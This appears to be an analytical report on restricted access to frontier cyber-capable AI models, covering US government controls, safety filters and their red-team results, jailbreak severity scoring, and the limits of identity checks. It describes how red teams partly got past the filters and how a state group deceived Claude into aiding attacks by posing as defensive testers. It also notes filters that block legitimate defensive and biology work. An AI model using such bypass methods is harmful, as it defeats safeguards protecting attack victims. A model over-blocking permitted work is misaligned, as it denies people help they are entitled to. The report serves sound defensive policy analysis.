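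On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what criteria the department had used, whether it had tested other models against them, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

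Commerce loosened the ban on 26 June by basing access on a list of approved organisations instead of nationality. Those organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that more than 100 US institutions were on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list made the rule workable because Anthropic could recognise its customers' accounts.

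The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also kept consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5 back, although the licence requirement had ended. That joint review is now part of the normal application process for Specialized Access.

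OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to about 20 partners that the government had individually approved, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI called this a limited preview at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company proposed names and officials gave feedback. Commerce's AI testing centre then examined the model, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public got Sol on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but refusing would have carried an obvious risk, because two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

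### Who should decide?

OpenAI argued for objective criteria in April, before the government became involved. It did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead, it said, a company should verify identities, look for signs of trustworthiness and automate the decision as far as possible, so that a small hospital has the same chance of getting access as a large bank. The basic level of OpenAI's programme fits this description fairly well, but the highest tiers fit it less closely because OpenAI chose their first users itself.

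Companies also have a security reason to keep some discretion. If a company published exactly which documents guarantee approval, a hostile state could set up a front company that had them all. Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for Red Team Access but warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. An earlier version of its help page listed further considerations, including the laws of the applicant's country, the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police organisations. These are reasonable concerns, but an applicant can't easily tell how much each one counts, or show that Anthropic has judged it wrongly.

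Choosing who gets access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. The AI companies sell their own security tools, such as OpenAI's Codex Security and Google's CodeMender, so a security firm may need a competitor's permission to offer its customers a comparable product.

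Government approval would remove the companies' conflict of interest, and officials may know about threats that a company does not. Critics in June objected mainly to how the government used its power. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, who called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". They also report critics' warnings that officials could favour some companies without published criteria or an appeal process. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that the directive amounted to the compulsory approval that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

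Anthropic does not oppose a government veto in principle, but it wants the power to block unsafe releases to be based on a statute, a transparent and fair procedure, and technical evidence. OpenAI was more reserved and said that government control over early access should not become the "long-term default". Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write the standards if the federal government wants to switch models on and off. A statute could require reasons for decisions and allow appeals, which neither the companies' terms nor the June letters did, even where the detailed criteria have to stay secret.

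### Defenders outside the circle

Foreign defenders were the most exposed in June. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, so most countries had none. The directive cut off the members abroad without warning. Axios noted that allied countries lost part of their defensive capability, and the first list of approved organisations restored access only in the United States. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible. The security team at a foreign power grid therefore depends on the US government, in which it has no vote, for the highest tier of access.

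Independent researchers have an easier route than they did in the spring. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked its author's work one morning and Anthropic approved the author for the verification programme that afternoon. The author defends the system as a way in for people willing to work under their own name. One successful application is little evidence of how the system treats researchers who lack accepted documents or have reasons to stay anonymous. Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester who wants more access has to apply as a firm. A small firm without outside recognition, such as credit for a recently discovered flaw, needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration.

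For small organisations, money and staff can matter as much as permission. OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits to defenders, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The June executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. Many of these organisations have nobody who could use such a model well, so they may benefit more from an approved security firm running it for them than from their own account. Anthropic's rules on managed services permit this arrangement.

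## How well do filters keep the stronger capability from ordinary users?

Most people will never apply for trusted access, so they will use only the public version of a model. Claude Fable 5 is the clearest test of how well filters work, because only its safeguards keep ordinary users from using the full hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5.

That ability is much stronger than what the public can get from a weaker model for writing exploits, but only slightly stronger for finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts with its safeguards off, while Claude Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback for hacking requests, succeeded in 8.8%. In another test, models had to trigger a known flaw from a rough description. Mythos 5 did this for 83.8% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 for 78.1%.

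### What happens to a request

Fable 5 has two filters against hacking. The first is a probe, which monitors the model's internal activity as it processes a request. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model called the safeguard classifier checks it too. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The second check takes more compute, so it runs only on conversations that already look suspicious. Some of the theoretical limits on filters don't apply to the probe, because it has access to more than the text.

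Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its own automated attackers generated. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools, because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

Anthropic made Fable's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which usually reaches only the answers that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. Getting an answer that would help an attacker requires a much stronger jailbreak.

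After a block in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user of the switch. Software developers who connect their programs directly to Fable get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have chosen to use the fallback. Honest users need this information to understand why an answer got worse, but it also lets attackers know at once which attempts have failed.

The filters can also trigger partway through a task. In a test of exploit writing against the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. These runs did not include attempts to evade the filters.

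The last step comes after the conversation, when Anthropic can search its 30-day logs for new jailbreaks, false alarms, and attacks spread over many requests. The logs include traffic from business customers. Anthropic promises to record every time an employee looks at the data and not to train models on it.

Business customers objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic relaxed it in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system in which customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. Review by the customer may work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, but it is much weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model.

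### What the red teams found

Anthropic's stated standard for Fable 5 is that its filters should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The company does not expect them to be unbreakable, and says it will update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. The table lists the main attempts to get past the hacking filters, as described in the system cards for Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1.

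| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
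| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of simple tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, about five more looking for a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, four with help from a weaker model |
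| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 pieces of flawed code, 200 questions | No exploit, useful answers to two dual-use questions |

Anthropic's launch post mentions a bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, nearly all those hours went into the public bounty, where participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable itself, with Fable's classifier and a slightly different probe. Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. Unlike real attackers, participants could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

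The UK AI Security Institute's result is more informative because its staff are skilled and tested the final filters at their own discretion. They needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After two more days they had got partway into longer attacks, and they were still improving their method when Fable 5 launched. The institute warns that these times don't measure the filters' strength, because it had to adapt its methods quickly to an unfamiliar kind of test. Even so, the filters met Anthropic's standard of several days only for complete attacks.

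Less skilled attackers did far worse. Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, whereas specialists made progress within a day. These results would roughly satisfy a company worried mainly about opportunists, but they are less reassuring about criminal groups that can pay specialists.

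Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5, the stronger model, with its new filters. These tasks were mostly simple, though, and an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could often have completed them on Opus 4.8. The new filters therefore do little to limit what an attacker can do on simple tasks, and matter mainly for work that only Fable 5 does well.

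Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 raises a similar problem. In ten sessions, the testers got Fable to provide work that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explanations and repairs. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one with the help of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results without Fable's help. That is plausible because the testers were working on publicly documented flaws, but Anthropic does not claim to have measured this. If it is wrong, Fable contributed to an attack without breaking any of its rules, and a stricter classifier could have prevented that only by blocking ordinary programming help.

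### Has anyone found a universal jailbreak?

According to Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours testing the models before launch without finding a jailbreak. Within days of Fable 5's release, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied, according to Kovacs, a journalist at the trade publication SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content, though it could have missed misuse it did not recognise.

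On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 system card, dated 1 September, reports only that there is no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either model. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. The September statement therefore rules out less than the June one, since a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work might not count as critical. Trajectory Labs did look for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 and found none.

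Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards.

### The Amazon report

The best-known bypass of Fable 5 was much narrower than a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. These findings prompted the directive that took both models offline.

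Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the findings that Anthropic showed her and did not consider them a jailbreak. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her describing the work as "Defense Oriented Prompting" that used "capabilities defenders need". She thought the government had undermined its own aim if that aim was national defence. Amazon would not discuss the details. A spokesperson told Ma only that governments often ask the company for advice on possible security risks.

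Moussouris had seen the evidence, and her description fits what is publicly known about it. But an attacker could send the same prompts, so her description doesn't settle whether Fable should have answered them. Whether the answers would have helped an attacker is the more useful question.

Anthropic tested this by giving the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the report. Every model tested could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed nothing that required a Mythos-class model.

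The test is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is, since a prompt that gets Fable to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. Someone responsible for national security could reasonably have wanted to know whether it would before leaving the model online. To find out, they would have needed to try the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find.

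The government has never explained its view in comparable detail, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Ma's request for comment. The directive suggests that officials considered the bypass serious. Yet Anthropic says that researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre examined both the old filters, whose failure had led to the ban, and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

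Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The figure applies to only one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop a new one. The new classifier also caused more false alarms in routine programming.

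Anthropic loosened its restrictions two months after Fable 5 returned. Since 1 September, Fable 5.1 has let any user search source code for flaws, so the public can now openly ask for much of what the Amazon researchers needed a special technique to get. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is how most commercial software is distributed, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It also blocks writing exploits.

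The change makes sense if finding flaws is no longer a rare skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to find flaws in widely used free software without any hints. Mythos 5.1 did no better than Claude Opus 5, a less restricted public model, at causing at least a crash (78.7% of trials versus 79.4%). But Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on only four.

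### How bad is a jailbreak?

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the government and the company had no common way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
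- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the result, but they may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software. At the highest level, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

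A technique that gives no capability gain scores CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Judging by Anthropic's test, the Amazon findings would probably have scored CJS-0, yet the government treated them as grounds for restricting a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. A shared scale might have prevented such a large disagreement, but only if both sides had accepted capability gain as the first criterion. Anthropic wrote that criterion while defending itself against the directive, and it benefits from a rule that treats its model as safe enough whenever other models can do the same things.

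The rule is still reasonable for deciding whether to block a single model, but it is a poor guide to the total danger. As public models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even if the attack it enables does as much damage as before.

### What the filters cost honest users

The rarer malicious requests are, the larger the share of a filter's flags that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,000.

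A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it checks only the 10,098 flagged requests and is as accurate as the first. It would flag about 98 malicious requests and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the final flags would be right. In practice, two filters tend to make mistakes on the same requests, such as those from penetration testers, so the improvement is smaller.

The example also shows why a fallback is better than a refusal. If about 99% of flags are wrong, a company can't fairly close an account over one flag, and its staff can't investigate them all. Sending a wrongly flagged request to a weaker model does little harm, because the honest user still gets an answer, and for many questions that answer is good enough.

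The real filters stop more than 1% of harmless traffic because Anthropic designed them to cover whole subjects, accepting less precision so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. At launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. They affected biologists far more than people who used Fable to write letters.

Benchmarks give an idea of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, so the filters probably account for most of the difference. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 zero on every task in which the filters intervened.

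Anthropic has reduced these problems since the launch, most of all with the August revision of its biology filter, which cut fallbacks by about 85%. It had started with a very broad filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. For the revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. Blocked requests now go to Opus 5, which is stronger than the model that handled them at launch.

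The filters still blocked dual-use questions from professional biologists, so Anthropic set up a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers Mythos 5.1 with looser biology filters. By September, the program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government.

Anthropic also expects the hacking filters on Fable 5.1 to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than the previous filters on Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from the decision to allow searches for flaws in source code, which would reduce interventions even if the filters were no better at judging requests. The new filters also block less purely defensive programming, which Anthropic had never meant to block, though Fable 5.1 still stops more of this work than Opus 5 does.

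Reducing false alarms would not be worthwhile if many more harmful requests got through. There is some evidence that this did not happen for hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of its test for recognising harmful requests, and that the model resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. For biology, Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. How much the classifier misses matters more in biology, because a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

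On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

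## Can identity checks keep malicious users out of an AI service?

A know-your-customer check can confirm an applicant's name, employer and business registration. The AI company can also ask what the applicant wants the model for and how well they protect their accounts and computers. It can verify some of the answers but has to trust the applicant on the rest. Anthropic, for example, has applicants to its Cyber Verification Program attest that they meet the security requirements of their tier.

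This information describes applicants only at the time they apply. It doesn't show their true purpose, how they will behave later, or who will actually use the account. AI companies have reported many cases of people exploiting these gaps, but nearly all involved ordinary accounts, which companies do little to check, so the cases are weak evidence about strict vetting.

### False names and false purposes

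In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and convinced it that it was helping with defensive tests. No human asked them for proof. An employer check would at least have required them to show that such a firm existed and employed them, though a state could arrange that.

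The operators of the largest known frauds instead wanted the models' answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of running such campaigns. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so the three went through resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

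Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, describes a larger campaign that Anthropic reported to US senators in June and blamed on operators linked to Alibaba. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that a campaign against OpenAI reached 15,000 suspicious users before the company stopped it on 28 July. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot, but has published no evidence for this.

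| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or prompts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Anthropic in February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | nearly 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July 2026 only | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

Such users are hard to catch one at a time because the average account's activity looks ordinary. Four prompts in two days could come from anyone trying out a chatbot, and even the Alibaba figure is only about 26 exchanges per account per day. Anthropic recognised the February campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

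These were ordinary accounts, with the partial exception of any opened through security research programmes. Anthropic lists these programmes, educational accounts and start-ups as the routes people most often exploited to set up false accounts, and it has since tightened verification for all three. It doesn't say how strict the earlier checks were or how many impostors came through the security programmes, so we can't tell from this case whether a strict check would have stopped them.

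Distillation is also a poor guide to other kinds of misuse. A distiller needs an enormous number of answers, which would be very expensive to collect under a programme that allows each organisation only 25 or 75 users. A criminal who wants to break into one company may need only a single account for a few days. The criminal therefore has more reason to invest in one convincing false identity, and leaves no pattern across thousands of accounts for the AI provider to detect.

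OpenAI's bans in 2026 show some forms a false identity can take. In February it banned accounts whose users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In August it banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel, which OpenAI considers the core of a Russian influence operation. The institute insists it is legitimate. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute's website listed well-known scholars as contributors, some of whom had died before the institute was founded. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined were real academic work under the wrong authors' names.

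All these disguises were meant for the public. The Burke accounts were ordinary ChatGPT accounts whose users had hidden that they were in Russia, and there is no sign that the institute applied for trusted access. But it had an 18-month-old website, a list of publications and a few people who represented it at conferences. An automated check might have accepted all of that. A person making phone calls would have done better, because one of the listed authors learned from a Fortune journalist that the institute was using her name.

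### Stolen, shared and resold access

Someone else can also take over an honest user's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, who stole API keys for AI services during their break-ins. One of them used a stolen key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's systems. The report does not say that the key's owner belonged to an access programme.

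Anthropic now limits keys under Defense Access to seven days, which would have shortened those three weeks unless the thief could also steal the replacement key. A week is still a long time for an attacker who works with AI. In another of the group's break-ins, an intruder went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Account theft matters more when the victim is a vetted user because the thief can also exploit the victim's trusted status, as SecurityBrief points out. OpenAI has responded by requiring individual members to own a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. It gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply, according to its *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The requirement makes it much harder to use a stolen password remotely, but it doesn't stop a member from lending the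 key to a colleague.

Some users share or sell access on purpose. In a joint warning about Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes the resellers' suppliers, which include account farms, sellers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers of fake credentials. Some suppliers exploit people who provide their biometric data. The face and passport behind an account may therefore be genuine even though their owner never uses the account.

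Stricter sign-up rules have not ended the trade in access to AI services. A congressional committee found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after US companies tightened their controls, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A commentary in Lawfare predicts that sellers will adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban because there is so much money in AI.

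That prediction is plausible for models that anyone can buy, but vetted accounts are harder to replace, and a reseller would risk losing one with each customer. OpenAI forbids members of its Daybreak programme to resell access or share it with outsiders. The ban is hard to enforce against a member who runs a few requests for a friend, but selling access to hundreds of strangers would produce traffic unlike that of a single security team.

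### Insiders, suppliers and governments

The best-documented breach of a restricted programme began on 7 April 2026, the day the programme was announced. A handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was reserving for members of Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the breach two weeks later. The group had used the model regularly in the meantime, and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

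The group got in through an Anthropic contractor's computer environment, apparently with help from someone who worked there. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked the model only for simple things, such as creating websites, and did not try any hacking.

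This was a failure by an insider and a supplier. The contractor worked for Anthropic and was not one of the vetted customers, so even a perfect check on every Glasswing member would not have prevented it. The harm was small because the intruders happened to be curious hobbyists. Anthropic said publicly that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, and nothing suggests that its own monitoring had noticed the group earlier, although strangers should have been easier to notice among so few legitimate users than on a public service.

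An insider may also have an excellent professional record. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. If true, this person had the kind of credential that helps a small firm get Red Team Access.

A government could also compel a vetted organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic weighs this risk when it reviews applications, but documents can only show which laws an organisation is subject to. Even the organisation may not know whether a government will use those laws.

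A customer's ownership can make it harder to decide whether to serve them. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The US Defense Department lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military. The sales are legal, and nobody is hiding who the customers are, but providers disagree about whether to accept them. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in permitted countries, while Anthropic refuses to serve any foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.

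### How the risk grows with the number of partners

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos at the time of the breach. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought this probably meant thousands of people. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said that a leak "was bound to happen" and became more likely with every organisation Anthropic added.

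A simple calculation shows how fast such a risk can grow. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of suffering a breach, independently of the others. With *n* partners, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

That chance is about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200, the number Glasswing had reached by June. Keeping it at 10% with 200 partners would require cutting each partner's risk from 1% to about 0.05%.

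The same arithmetic applies to employees. If 200 organisations each gave access to 25 people, 5,000 people would have it. If each person had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of turning malicious, the chance of at least one case in a year would again be about 39%.

The 1% is an assumption, and real partners do not fail independently, because many rely on the same suppliers. If each partner's risk stays the same, shared weaknesses make a year without any breach more likely, but a single breach can affect many partners at once. The calculation also ignores how bad a breach is. Someone who uses a partner's account for a day gains far less than someone who steals the weights, because the company can close the account.

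### Has a vetted member abused access?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a vetted member abusing an access programme. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, which involved distillation. But for most of that time, the Cyber Verification Program covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, which attackers misused. Anthropic does not say whether any of those attackers had verified accounts.

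The record is also too short to prove much. Two hundred partners over six months amount to 100 partner-years. If each partner had a 1% chance per year of abusing its access or losing it to an intruder, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases in that time. Even at 3% per year, the chance would be about 5%. Both chances would be higher if some cases went unnoticed or were never made public.

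Attackers may not have needed the restricted models yet. Anthropic links one group in its report to Russian state espionage. That group targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude in every phase of its operations, without a Mythos-class model. If ordinary accounts are enough for such work, that partly explains why there is no known abuse by vetted users.

### What a check achieves when it isn't perfect

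Even a check that some malicious users pass can make misuse harder. The distillers could continue after a ban because ordinary accounts are cheap. To replace a banned account that had Red Team Access, they would need another registered organisation with a credible security record, and they would have to wait for approval again. A state could manage that, but many criminals would find it easier to use an open-weight model or no model at all.

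Vetting also ties what happens in an account to a name. In the February campaigns, Anthropic had to work out who was behind the accounts from technical traces, and it traced some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. With a vetted account, investigators start with a name and an employer. A professional tester who misuses the model can lose their career and face prosecution. That risk deters people within reach of the law, but not spies whose government protects them. If the account was stolen, the name can also lead investigators to the wrong person.

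When a company does discover misuse, it can act at once. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw any member's access. But withdrawing access only prevents further use, so a member who has already obtained a working exploit keeps it.

Finally, a company knows what to expect from a vetted user. If a bank has said it will test its own systems, a session aimed at somebody else's server stands out, whereas the same session from an unknown user could have many explanations. Some of OpenAI's rules make this comparison easier. Members must work in the workspace or project named in their approval, and the looser safeguards stay off until someone switches them on. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, they must also connect from pre-agreed internet addresses.

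The advantage is smallest for penetration testers. The AI company can't tell a permitted test from a crime unless it knows which clients agreed to be tested, and a dishonest tester can falsely claim that a client agreed.

### What logs add

Once investigators suspect misuse, they can use logs to find earlier sessions and connected accounts, and to warn the victims. After detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning more accounts and notifying affected organisations as it went. The operators had split their attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate, so investigators would have learned little from individual requests.

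Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, want companies to go further and compare their records with those of other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could be dangerous in security work, because an honest user who was wrongly suspected might unknowingly install a faulty repair.

If a provider stores none of a customer's data, it can still filter requests as they arrive, but it can't find out afterwards what an intruder obtained from a stolen account. A customer may have good reasons to accept this. For example, the logs of a bank's security review would be valuable to a thief because they would list flaws the bank has not yet fixed.

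The companies handle this differently. OpenAI grants exemptions from data storage separately from Daybreak approval, and it requires customers who combine an exemption with GPT-6 Cyber to set up an extra arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's programme normally requires human review of automated alarms, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, through which some customers use Claude, does not yet support that review. Anthropic therefore gives Bedrock customers the stronger capabilities only if they are already exempt from data storage, and it may never be able to examine those customers' conversations.

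## How reliable are such checks in banking, gene synthesis and cloud computing?

AI companies have little experience vetting users. Banks, firms that set up companies for clients, and suppliers of synthetic DNA have done it for much longer, and researchers have tested some of their checks by posing as customers.

### Company formation

A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, but criminals want ones that nobody can trace to their owners. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering, therefore expects countries to ensure that the authorities can identify the owner. In practice this depends on the firms that form companies for clients, because often nobody else collects the owner's identity documents.

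For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms follow the rule by sending 7,466 inquiries from 21 invented consultants to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email, the consultant asked what a company would cost and which documents the firm would need. In the baseline version, he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. In another, he came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to what the consultant had written.

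Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The table shows the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an anonymous company, counting firms that never answered.

| Firms or customer | Approaches per anonymous offer |
|---|---|
| Firms in tax havens | 25.2 |
| Firms in developing countries | 12 |
| Firms in rich countries | 7.8 |
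| US firms (separate sample) | 10.9 |
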